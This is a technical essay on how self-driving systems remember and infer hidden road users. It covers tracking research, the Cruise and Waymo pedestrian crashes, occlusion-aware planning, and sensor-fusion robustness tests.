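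Much of that training uses nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, with labelled boxes around road users twice a second. Developers normally remove every box that contains no lidar or radar returns. So when a car disappears behind a bus, its box is removed too, and a network that keeps reporting the car gets a worse training score. The official test also counts a prediction for the hidden car as a false detection.

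The rules affect many objects. Papais and colleagues count about 30% of the road users in nuScenes as unobservable at any given moment, including many close to the car. "Unobservable" here means without lidar or radar returns, so some of these objects may still have been visible to the cameras, such as cars too far away for a laser pulse to hit. The share that no sensor registered is therefore probably smaller.

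### Training a network to keep them

Papais and colleagues built BeyondSight on top of SparseDrive to achieve object permanence, which means continuing to represent an object while no sensor registers it. Their definition covers only objects that a sensor has registered before. BeyondSight would therefore not have helped with the child in Santa Monica if the car's sensors had never registered the child before the child stepped out from behind the SUV.

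The network updates its queries in a cycle like that of a conventional tracker. It first moves the queries forward from the previous frame, using past motion and no image data. Next it compares them with the current images. The researchers trained this step only on observable objects, so that it would not learn to find image evidence where there is none. Finally, for each object, the network keeps the result from whichever step has the higher classification confidence, refines it, and estimates whether the object is currently observable. Unlike a Kalman filter, the network does not produce calibrated probabilities. The additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5% and reduce speed from 6.1 to 6.0 frames a second.

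To train the network on hidden objects, the researchers also added 396,000 boxes to nuScenes and called the result nuScenes-Permanence. About two thirds of the new boxes were already in the original annotations, but developers had been discarding them because they had no sensor returns. The researchers placed another 11,000 along smooth paths between two sightings of an object. The remaining 119,000 belong to objects that did not reappear before the scene ended, so a forecasting network or a simple motion rule predicted their positions.

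On this data, the mAP for hidden objects rose from 0 with the ordinary SparseDrive to 0.249 with BeyondSight. For observable objects it barely changed, from 0.415 to 0.421. The researchers also added the components one at a time, with both the old and the new labels, and the table gives the resulting mAP for hidden objects.

| System | Standard labels | Labels that include hidden objects |
|---|---|---|
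| SparseDrive | 0 | 0.021 |
| With the motion-only step | 0 | 0.126 |
| With the merging step as well | 0 | 0.194 |
| With added training on hidden objects | not tested | 0.213 |
| Full BeyondSight | not tested | 0.249 |

The new architecture achieved nothing on hidden objects when trained with the standard labels, and the new labels achieved very little without the new architecture. The new labels also lowered SparseDrive's score on observable objects from 0.415 to 0.403, perhaps because its single image-based step now had to learn to report objects that were not visible. This is good evidence that the standard labels cause much of the forgetting, but changing them is not enough to fix it.

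A score of 0.249 is still low, even for a lenient test. A prediction counts as correct if it is close enough to the labelled position, and the permitted distance grows with the time out of view. For a pedestrian who was walking steadily at 1.4 metres per second and has been out of view for three seconds, the formula adds 1.4 metres to the normal tolerance. The test needs some allowance like this because many of the labelled positions are themselves estimates.

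Memories also go stale:

| Time since last observable | Share of hidden objects kept | Share of "hidden object" predictions that match none |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 62% | 85% |
| 2–4 seconds | 53% | 89% |
| 4–6 seconds | 35% | 98% |

Even in the first two seconds, most of the hidden objects that BeyondSight reports are not there. Many of these predictions may have low confidence, in which case a planner could give them little weight. But a planner that treated them all as real would brake constantly for objects that aren't there, while a strict confidence threshold would make it lose some of the real ones again.

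### Does remembering improve the driving?

Over the whole test set, BeyondSight's planned paths were on average 0.54 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.61 metres for SparseDrive. The share of plans that led to a collision was 0.07% for BeyondSight and 0.08% for SparseDrive. Both used the same planner, so the improvement came from the planner's input.

Papais and colleagues then picked 600 samples in which a hidden, moving road user would come within 12 metres of the car's planned path over the next four seconds. In these samples, the average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.64 to 0.56 metres, and the collision rate roughly halved, from 0.163 to 0.08. If these rates are percentages, as in the main results, they amount to about one collision in 600 samples against half a collision, a fraction that is possible because the rate is averaged over three time horizons.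 One or two samples could account for the whole difference. The reduction in distance is firmer evidence, though a path closer to the human driver's is not always safer.

All of these tests use recorded drives, so the car goes where its human driver took it, whatever path the software proposes, and other road users don't react to the proposed path. The tests therefore can't show whether slowing early and gently for a hidden cyclist would have prevented an emergency later, or whether false memories would have made the car brake every few minutes.

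The reconstructed labels are also biased towards smooth motion. nuScenes-Permanence does not cover sudden stops or turns behind an obstacle, as the researchers acknowledge, and a remembered position is most misleading in those cases. The forecasting network that supplied some of the labels was adapted from SparseDrive, so it may fail in some of the same cases as the system under test.

### How a remembered position goes wrong

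Reconstructed labels may not be necessary. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) trained a video system without any labels, using only the moments when objects reappear. Such systems store each object in a slot, which, like a query, is a list of numbers that persists from frame to frame. Ordinarily the network rewrites every slot on every frame. When a cyclist rides in front of a parked car, the network updates the car's slot from the part of the image that now shows the cyclist, and the slot ends up following the cyclist.

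iSEE splits each slot into appearance and position. When the image evidence for an object at its last location falls below half of its earlier peak, the system freezes the appearance and lets only the position change. It moves the position along with whatever now occupies the place where the object disappeared. If a cone covers a ball and carries it away, the remembered ball travels with the cone. Once the evidence rises above 90% of its peak, normal updating resumes. The system learns how to move hidden positions by comparing its guess with the place where the object comes back into view.

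In computer-generated scenes with a fixed camera, iSEE returned objects to their own slot after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for the system it builds on. In the hardest cases, where a container carried the object away, iSEE's predicted position was close enough in 79% of the frames on average, compared with 42% for assuming the object stayed where it was last visible. With a moving camera, iSEE's figure fell to 46%, which matters for cars and robots because their cameras move. On real driving video, iSEE recovered the right car after 48% of occlusions, compared with 87% for a tracker trained with labels, but the researchers found only 39 such occlusions.

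Their examples of failure are useful beyond this one system:

- The predicted position moves in the wrong direction.
- It moves although the object has stayed where it was.
- It stays where it was although the object has moved.
- The slot was already on the wrong object when the occlusion began.
- The predicted box is too small to overlap the real object enough to count.
- Normal updating resumes while the object is still out of view, and the slot attaches itself to something else.
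- The slot switches to another object that looks similar.

Paudel and colleagues do not report how common each failure is. The undersized box is partly a product of the scoring, but the other failures have clear counterparts on a road. If a van sets off while hidden by a bus and its remembered position doesn't change, the van's new location looks free. If the remembered position of a parked car drifts, the system can put the car in the middle of a lane. Better memory can't fix a slot that was on the wrong object from the start, because the system would still be remembering the wrong object.

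### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its lane. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the crash it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024) used it to reconstruct the crash and draw safety lessons in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Parts of the analysis are blacked out, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents Cruise in the best possible light.

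| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The taxi begins tracking the pedestrian and labels her correctly |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk ahead against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has accelerated to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, with oncoming traffic in her way |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software drops her track and afterwards picks her up only intermittently |
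| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

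Exponent found no fault in the sensors or the computer hardware. The taxi tracked the woman accurately until the Nissan hit her. She then went over the Nissan's bonnet and onto its roof, and the tracking became unreliable within a second. The published pages don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that she no longer moved or looked like a pedestrian, so her detections didn't fit the predicted position or the expected shape.

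The taxi eventually braked because it detected occupied space ahead, not because it was tracking a person. A memory like BeyondSight's, which relies on smooth motion, would probably have put her in the wrong place too. But it could still have kept a record that a person was within a few metres, even though her position had become very uncertain.

### Could the taxi have stopped in time?

Exponent calculated that the taxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her completely. She landed in its lane at just that moment, which left no time for processing. Koopman takes the figure as proof that stopping in time was physically possible, which is true only if the taxi could respond instantly. Braking earlier than it did, 0.25 seconds before impact, would probably have reduced the force of the impact.

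The stronger criticism is that the software had earlier predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path. The goal it assigned to her, crossing and leaving the taxi's lane, had been correct until then, but the software did not account for the possibility that a car would hit her and change where she went.

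After the Nissan struck her, the taxi could have stopped short of her if it had started braking within 2.1 seconds. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first impact. That is convincing for a human driver, because Exponent allows two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 to brake, and only 2.9 were available. It is less convincing for a computer, because people are hit in the next lane so rarely that a car would lose very little by braking whenever it registers this.

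### From a lost track to the wrong task goal

The taxi's collision software selected its response partly by where the impact had occurred, which it estimated from tracking data recorded just beforehand. By then the woman lay so close to the front of the taxi that the car's body hid most of her from the lidars. They detected only one leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

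The taxi treated the impact as a side collision, so it adopted a new task goal of pulling over into the outermost lane to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state away from traffic. For a frontal collision with a person, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the location as a stopping point. The taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped and reached 7.7 mph with the woman trapped beneath it.

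The wrong position caused more harm here than any wrong label. Cruise's collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the changing classification did not affect which manoeuvre it chose. Cruise acknowledged in a public statement that the taxi had misclassified the impact as a side collision and that the map error had contributed.

### What was unsensed, and what the software did not use

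The true sensor gap was small. Just before impact, the lidars could not detect most of the woman's body, and afterwards she was largely underneath the car, out of their view. A lidar covering the ground directly in front of the bumper might have kept the car from misidentifying the side of impact.

A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the taxi's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. An earlier camera frame showed the Nissan hitting her. The system had followed her for more than half a minute, lost her a few metres away, and then registered a collision. A person in the driver's seat would have put these facts together, and Exponent says that an attentive driver would not have driven on without finding out what happened.

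The wheels also supplied evidence of the woman under the car. At 3.8 seconds the left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion, and two seconds later the mismatch between the wheels triggered a fault state that made the car stop. The software classified this as a problem with the car's ability to drive and never linked it to a person underneath. The stop probably still spared her further injury, since the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet.

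Remote staff were connected by video and audio within five seconds and could tell that the taxi had hit someone, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should not have moved until the position of every nearby pedestrian was known, including anyone who might be under it. That rule would have worked here without better sensors or a better tracker, because it requires only a record that a pedestrian had been close by and that the system had lost track of her.

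Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the recall of the collision software in all 950 of the company's driverless systems. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this defect could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it named a pedestrian lying low in the car's path as a case that could trigger the defect. According to Cruise, the updated collision software would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October. The filing mentions no change to how the tracker handles a person it has lost.

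## How can a system infer what lies in a place it has not seen?

A tracker can keep a record of a pedestrian who walks behind a van, but not of one who was already there when the car turned into the street. In the second case, the software has to rely on more general knowledge, such as how fast a person can run, how often people stand behind vans, or why the driver ahead might have just braked.

### Assuming that somebody is there

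The most cautious planners treat every hidden area as occupied. The software marks which parts of the road and pavement its sensors currently cover, then places imaginary road users, called phantoms, along the edges of the areas they don't. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) models each phantom as a single point so that it can represent someone as small as a child or a cyclist.

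Next, the software calculates the phantom's forward reachable set, which contains every state the phantom could reach within a given time. If a pedestrian can run at 3 metres per second, after one second the set includes every spot within 3 metres of where she started. The planner accepts a path only if the car can avoid these sets or stop before reaching them.

The true speed of a hidden road user is unknown, so the planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) deliberately overestimates the range of positions and speeds that road user could have. In tests at three intersections, where both stationary and moving objects blocked the view, the planner prevented every collision and still got through traffic reasonably fast.

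Such a guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. The phantom vehicles in the 2023 model may break the speed limit, but they always stay on the road and drive along their lane. The model therefore doesn't cover a van reversing out of a driveway, and the planner could steer into the van's path while following all its rules.

### The speed limit at a blind corner

The worst case sets a limit on speed. If somebody could step out at a distance d ahead, the distance the car covers while it reacts, plus the distance it needs for braking, must not exceed d:

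vt + v²/2a ≤ d

Here v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration. Take a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s². At 17 mph, or 7.6 m/s, the car covers 2.3 metres before it brakes and 4.1 metres while braking, about 6.4 metres in all. If somebody can emerge 5 metres ahead, that is too fast. Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

which for 5 metres is 6.5 m/s, or about 14.6 mph. The table compares this car with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard.

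| Distance at which someone could emerge | Limit with 0.3 s reaction | Limit with 1.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 8.0 mph | 2.8 mph |
| 5 m | 14.6 mph | 6.5 mph |
| 10 m | 22.2 mph | 11.9 mph |
| 20 m | 33.0 mph | 20.7 mph |

People routinely drive past parked vans at well over the speeds in the right-hand column, accepting a small risk that a strict worst-case rule forbids.

The strict rule becomes unworkable on a street lined with parked cars, because somebody could step out of any gap, including one right beside the front bumper. Suppose the driverless car's path is 1 metre from the parked cars, and a child could run out at 3 metres per second. She would cross that metre in 0.33 seconds. If the car must stop before she reaches its path, the reaction time leaves only 0.03 seconds for braking. Braking at 7 m/s² reduces its speed by only 0.23 m/s in that time, so the car can go no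 faster than about half a mile an hour. A 200-metre street would take it 14 minutes, which would make its task goal of reaching an address practically impossible. With 2 metres of clearance, the limit rises to 5.7 mph.

Designers therefore try to shrink the set of phantoms without giving up the guarantee. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes an earlier method that assumed an object might emerge at the highest possible speed at any moment, and another, by Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff, that used the road layout and traffic rules to narrow the possibilities. The narrower set lets the vehicle drive faster but no longer covers people who break the rules it relies on.

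Earlier readings can also rule out obstacles in part of a hidden area. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) divides the road into a grid and tracks which cells could contain a hidden obstacle. At each time step, it expands this set by the farthest distance an obstacle could have moved, rounded up to whole cells. Suppose a car's sensors showed that a 10-metre stretch was empty just before a bus blocked it from view. People entering from both ends at 3 metres per second would need about 1.7 seconds to reach the middle, so the planner can treat the middle as empty until then. This doesn't help with a place that was hidden from the start.

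### Weighting the possibility

Unlike worst-case planners, probabilistic planners distinguish between a van on an industrial road at midnight and one outside a school at 8:30 in the morning. They usually model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the unknown state includes whether a person is behind the van, and choose the action with the best expected result.

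How much caution this produces depends on the chance of a collision and the weight the designer gives to a collision. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph for the 20 metres beside a van adds 1.2 seconds. If the designer counts one collision as equal to 1,000 hours of delay, slowing down is worthwhile whenever it prevents a collision more often than about once in 3 million passes. With a weight of 10 hours, the threshold is about once in 30,000. The designer has to choose this weight even with better sensors.

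The probabilities are hard to estimate because they are so small. To be 95% confident that an event happens less than once in 3 million passes, a developer would need about 9 million passes in which it never happened. A large fleet can collect that many passes for parked vans in general, but not for one street at drop-off time. The software must base its estimate on places that seem similar, and if it uses data from quiet streets, it will drive too fast near a school.

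Probabilistic planning also has the advantage that it can account for what the car will find out next. A cautious driver approaching a blind corner may keep going for a moment because the view will open up while there is still room to brake. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, combine this reasoning with worst-case sets. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures, with branches for detecting somebody and for detecting nobody. It is less conservative than a planner that ignores future observations, but still guarantees against collisions under the model's assumptions. They demonstrated it in one difficult simulated scenario, which shows that the idea works but not how it would perform in ordinary traffic.

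*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives up some of the strictness for speed. It adds up the risk from hidden zones and uses two risk thresholds to set two speed limits, one for the car's intended path and one for a fallback path in case somebody appears. The result depends on the thresholds the designer chooses, much as it does with the penalty assigned to a collision.

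### Clues from other road users

A hidden pedestrian may be in plain view of another driver. Suppose a car in the next lane approaches a crosswalk, and its body hides whoever might be crossing in front of it. There is a 2% chance that someone is there. Drivers in that lane brake 90% of the time if there is a pedestrian and 5% of the time for some other reason. When the car brakes, the chance of a pedestrian becomes

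(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

If it drives on without braking, the chance falls to 0.2%. In either case, the car's own sensors have detected nothing new in the hidden area.

Prediction software often explains another driver's braking by assigning the driver a goal such as turning or parking. To infer what lies out of view, it must also account for the possibility that the driver is yielding to someone whom only the driver can see. If it assigns the goal "turning" too early, it discards the evidence that someone may be there.

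The method fails if the other driver hasn't noticed the pedestrian, because the lack of braking then wrongly suggests that no one is there. It can also count the same evidence several times. If three cars in a queue brake one after another, the second and third are probably reacting to the first. Software that treated each car's braking as independent evidence would raise its estimate of the chance of a pedestrian from 27% to 99%. A driver's habits may also differ from place to place, so someone who always yields at a marked crosswalk may not slow for a child in the middle of the block.

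Other clues come from the setting. If a system sees a crossing guard or a line of cars with their doors opening, it can infer that a hidden child is more likely, even if no one has reacted to a child yet.

### The collision in Santa Monica

Several such clues were present when a Waymo taxi hit a child on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the fullest account so far, draws on video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. At about 8:30 a.m., in clear weather, the taxi dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school. It then turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, went towards its front, and quickly crossed the road between it and a Chevrolet Suburban waiting ahead. The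 taxi, travelling at 17 mph, hit her near its front right headlight.

The other accounts give different descriptions of where she emerged. Waymo mentions only a tall SUV. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB says it was waiting in a queue at an intersection. The NTSB's account is probably the most reliable because of the video, though it is preliminary. The difference slightly affects what the software should have expected. A double-parked SUV near a school suggests a drop-off in progress, but until a door opens, a queue could be ordinary traffic.

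NTSB confirms that the car braked but gives no impact speed. Waymo puts it at just under 6 mph. Assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car would travel about 5.9 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, and 6.4 metres before stopping completely. If Waymo's figure is right, the car needed only about half a metre more to stop.

By the same calculation, a car that started at about 16 mph would have stopped just before it reached her, assuming she came out at the same distance ahead of it. Other plausible values for reaction time and braking hardly change this result, because a car moving at 6 mph has nearly stopped already.

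The speed limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. At 15 mph, the car would have needed 5.2 metres to stop. Its speed inside the school zone isn't public. It could have left the zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17 mph, so the published figures don't show that it broke the lower limit.

### Would a careful driver have been slower?

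Waymo says that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Assuming the same braking as before, that driver would have started to brake about 0.6 seconds after she emerged, which is a demanding standard for reaction time. Anyone who needed more than 0.8 seconds to start braking would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

But the modelled driver also approaches at 17 mph. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that the model starts with the conflict in view and ignores whether the driver should have been more cautious beforehand. In his view, a child appearing between cars at drop-off time is a normal event, and a careful driver would have allowed for it. He also notes in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that old drivers have much better safety records than young ones, despite their slower reflexes.

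The numbers support his point that approach speed matters. A driver with the modelled 0.6-second reaction time could have stopped within 5.9 metres from 13 mph. So a human who reacted half as quickly as the car would have avoided the collision by driving 4 mph slower, and the car would have avoided it by driving only about 1 mph slower.

They can't show how fast careful drivers go on that street at half past eight. Many human drivers might well have passed the queue at 20 mph or more. Measurements of ordinary traffic there on school mornings would help settle this. So would the video of the crash, which Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, has asked Waymo to release. A strict worst-case rule isn't a sensible standard either, since it would have required the car to crawl past the whole queue.

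NHTSA is examining how the system is meant to behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. It is too early to say that investigators have cleared the car, because the safety board's preliminary text leaves the probable cause open. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that the board had concluded the taxi did not behave recklessly, but the text contains no such conclusion. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the Santa Monica investigation without reporting any findings.

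### The record of the whole fleet

One collision is little evidence of how often driverless cars hit people. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were involved in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the about 93 expected at the human rate.

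The company counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA and takes the human rate from police records. It excludes human crashes on freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this increase, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%.

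An independent comparison supports this. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers their injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. That shouldn't affect the figure for pedestrians much.

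This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on similar streets. But the data doesn't isolate hidden pedestrians or school zones, and the average includes people who are driving drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. Koopman's standard is a careful and competent driver, and these figures include no comparable crash rate for such drivers. The cars could therefore be much safer than average overall and still drive too fast past a queue outside a school.

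### Can a video model fill in what is hidden?

Both the phantoms and the probabilities depend on the designer's choices. In principle, a system could instead learn from video what tends to be behind a van. World models are neural networks that predict how a scene will continue, and many now do so by generating realistic video. If such a model could reliably fill in the hidden parts of a scene, a planner might use it to estimate what is there.

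Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, tested something easier. They built 150 types of computer-animated scene. In 90, an object goes out of view, for example into a tunnel, behind a moving screen or under a cup. The other 60 test whether solid objects block, support and strike one another properly. Each model received the first half of a clip with a written description and had to generate what happened next. The test used two clips of each type, 300 in all.

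Twenty people compared pairs of results without knowing which models had made them. They judged how well each video matched the description, whether the motion was plausible and whether objects kept their number, colour and shape. The researchers converted 361 judgements into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. The average score is 1,500, and a model with a 200-point lead over another wins about three in four comparisons between them.

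| Model | How it makes the video | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Recreates the event from scratch | 1,724 |
| MiniMax H3 | Recreates the event from scratch | 1,724 |
| PWM-WROP | Continues the clip | 1,680 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Recreates the event from scratch | 1,650 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Edits the clip frame by frame | 1,493 |
| Grok Imagine | Continues the clip | 1,457 |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continues the clip | 1,248 |

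With only 50 to 52 judgements per model, the order of the top four is uncertain. The scores are also relative, so even the highest-scoring model may often be wrong. The frame-by-frame editors were at a disadvantage because they alter the period already shown and can't easily depict what comes after it.

The individual errors are more informative for a planner. When three balls rolled into a tunnel, Gemini Omni Flash produced four at the other end. In its pool break, seven balls became at least twelve before the collision, and one vanished when struck. Seedance 2.5 drew a screen over an empty part of the scene, and three objects appeared there when the screen moved away. In another clip, a ball was under one of three cups on a turntable. After the turntable made a half turn, Seedance lifted the wrong cup and showed the ball under it. A car that relied on such a model might brake for a cyclist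 who isn't there or miss a real one, and the video would look convincing in both cases.

Further training seems to help. PWM-WROP, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano that the researchers trained further on 1.5 million clips, scored 222 points more than Grok Imagine, the next best of the models that continue a clip. It ranked first when a screen covered stationary objects and third in the other two types of hiding task, but only eighth for collisions. The researchers warn that the models differ in design, so training alone may not explain the lead. They also didn't report a score for Cosmos3-Nano before the extra training, which would have been the most direct comparison. The training clips came from the same 150 types of scene as the test, so PWM-WROP had already trained on scenes similar to those in the test. It is unknown whether the improvement would carry over to real streets.

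All the hiding tasks show the model the object or describe it before the model has to account for it. A child who was behind the SUV from the start is a different problem, because the scene could be completed in many ways and one plausible video of an empty road is no evidence that the road is empty. A planner would need many samples, in which children appeared as often as they do in reality. Even then, if none of 100 generated videos of the queue on 24th Street showed a child stepping out, the model's own probability of that happening could still be as high as 3%.

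## Do more kinds of sensor close the gap?

A second kind of sensor can sometimes measure what the first one missed. When low sun washes a lorry out of the camera image, radar still detects it. Adding lidar to cameras doesn't help detect a child behind an SUV, because the SUV blocks both.

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the scene. How much it can help depends on whether the sensors fail at the same time. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian 5% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, both miss her 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But if one of those five percentage points comes from thick fog, which makes both sensors miss her, that figure rises to about 1.2%. This is nearly five times as high, although each sensor's own miss rate is still 5%. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would only lower it to about 1%.

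The software also has to use the extra sensor's data. In Tempe, Uber's radar had estimated the woman's speed, but the software discarded the estimate when the lidar detected her.

### A shared overhead map

Many recent detectors combine data from their sensors in a bird's-eye view, a map of the ground around the car seen from above. *MambaFusion* (2026), for example, covers 50 metres in each direction with a grid of 200 by 200 squares. For each square, the network computes features, lists of numbers that summarise the sensor data there.

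Lidar points are easy to place on the map because each has a measured position, but a camera pixel has only a direction and no distance. For each pixel, BEVFusion, a widely tested network, estimates the probability that the surface lies at each of a series of distances, and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight accordingly. If a cyclist could be 20 or 24 metres away, it puts some of the cyclist's features at each distance. It then joins the camera and lidar features for each map square into one list. Further layers use these lists to find the centres of objects and estimate their size, heading and speed.

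Nothing in this design makes the later layers use both sensors equally. *CCF* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the imbalance in a related detector, where the cameras and the lidar each propose possible objects. During training, the software pairs each real object with the proposal that fits it best, and the paired proposals get most of the useful correction. Lidar proposals were paired 37.5 times as often as camera proposals. When tested separately, the lidar proposals scored 67.8 mAP out of 100 and the camera proposals 18.4.

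In every condition tested, the camera detector's boxes were more accurate in the flat image than the lidar detector's boxes projected onto the same image. But the camera detector was worse at judging distance. Within 40 metres, its proposals were off by an average of 1.78 metres in clear daytime scenes and 3.01 metres in rain. Because lidar placed objects more accurately, the network got little training in using the cameras.

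### Occluding one sensor at a time

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues tested how partly blocking a sensor affects BEVFusion in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (November 2025). They used nuScenes recordings from six cameras and a lidar, and did not retrain the network. To occlude the cameras, they blurred patches of the images, which looks like fog or moisture on the lens. The outlines of these patches came from dirt in WoodScape, a collection of soiled-lens images. To occlude the lidar, they deleted up to 90% of its points at random. The lidar results in this table are for 90% deletion.

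| Sensors in use | Sensor occluded | mAP before | mAP after | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Cameras | 35.6 | 20.9 | 14.7 | 41% |
| Lidar | Lidar | 64.7 | 34.1 | 30.6 | 47% |
| Both | Cameras | 68.5 | 65.7 | 2.8 | 4% |
| Both | Lidar | 68.5 | 50.1 | 18.4 | 27% |

The lidar-only network lost twice as many points as the camera-only network, but it started with a higher score. Relative to their starting scores, each fault did similar damage to a system that used only the affected sensor.

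That makes the comparison between the last two rows fairer. The camera-only system lost 41% of its score in haze, while the fused system lost 4% in the same haze but still lost 27% with the lidar fault. BEVFusion therefore depends mainly on lidar for this task. The task favours lidar because a detection counts only if its position on the ground is close to the true one, and cameras do not measure distance directly.

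The cameras did contribute, and more so as the lidar data thinned out:

| Lidar points deleted | Lidar alone | Lidar and clear cameras | Gain from cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 68.5 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 | 4.7 |
| 70% | 54.7 | 62.9 | 8.2 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 | 16.0 |

In one scene with 90% of the points deleted, the fused network detected an object from the start, but the lidar-only network didn't detect it until five samples later, when it was closer. The samples were half a second apart, so the delay was 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 34 metres.

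### When a sensor goes completely

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* that BEVFusion's score fell to 0.2 when it received no lidar points, even though its cameras were working perfectly. With even a tenth of the points, it scored much higher. A version of BEVFusion that uses only cameras scores 35.6. The fused network had the same images but had never learned to detect objects from them without lidar, so the cameras did not work as a backup.

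Without the cameras, the fused network scored 58.8, also lower than the lidar-only version's 64.7. So a fused network can do worse with one working sensor than a simpler network designed for that sensor.

Performance also depends on which data are missing. When Park and colleagues kept only the lidar points in a 120-degree sector, a third of the full circle, BEVFusion scored 22.0. It scored 50.1 with a random tenth of the points from all directions. Those sparse points still give a rough distance to most objects. Outside the 120-degree sector, the network had only the cameras, which it couldn't use on their own.

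### Is simulated dirt like real dirt?

Randomly deleting lidar points thins the data evenly, but fog weakens the returns from distant objects first, and mud on the sensor's housing can block a whole direction until it comes off. Kumar and colleagues also occluded only one sensor at a time in the fused tests. Fog affects cameras and lidar together, so BEVFusion's score of 65.7 with hazy camera images and intact lidar data is weak evidence of how it would perform in fog.

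The same team has published a wider set of faults, Occluded nuScenes, described in Kumar, Brophy and colleagues' *Descriptor* (2025). It adds dirt, water blur, scratches and the WoodScape haze to the camera images. Its lidar scripts delete points at random or remove everything in a chosen direction. Its radar scripts switch off one of the five units, delete points, or shift them at random by a typical distance of 0.1 to 2 metres. Because the set is published, researchers can test different systems on exactly the same faults.

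To check that the simulated faults were realistic, the team inspected samples by eye and confirmed that the faults lowered the scores of three networks. Neither check involved comparing the simulated faults with real ones, and the team acknowledges that the simulations are only approximations. A better check would be to mount a clean camera beside a dirty one on the same car and compare what a detector misses with each.

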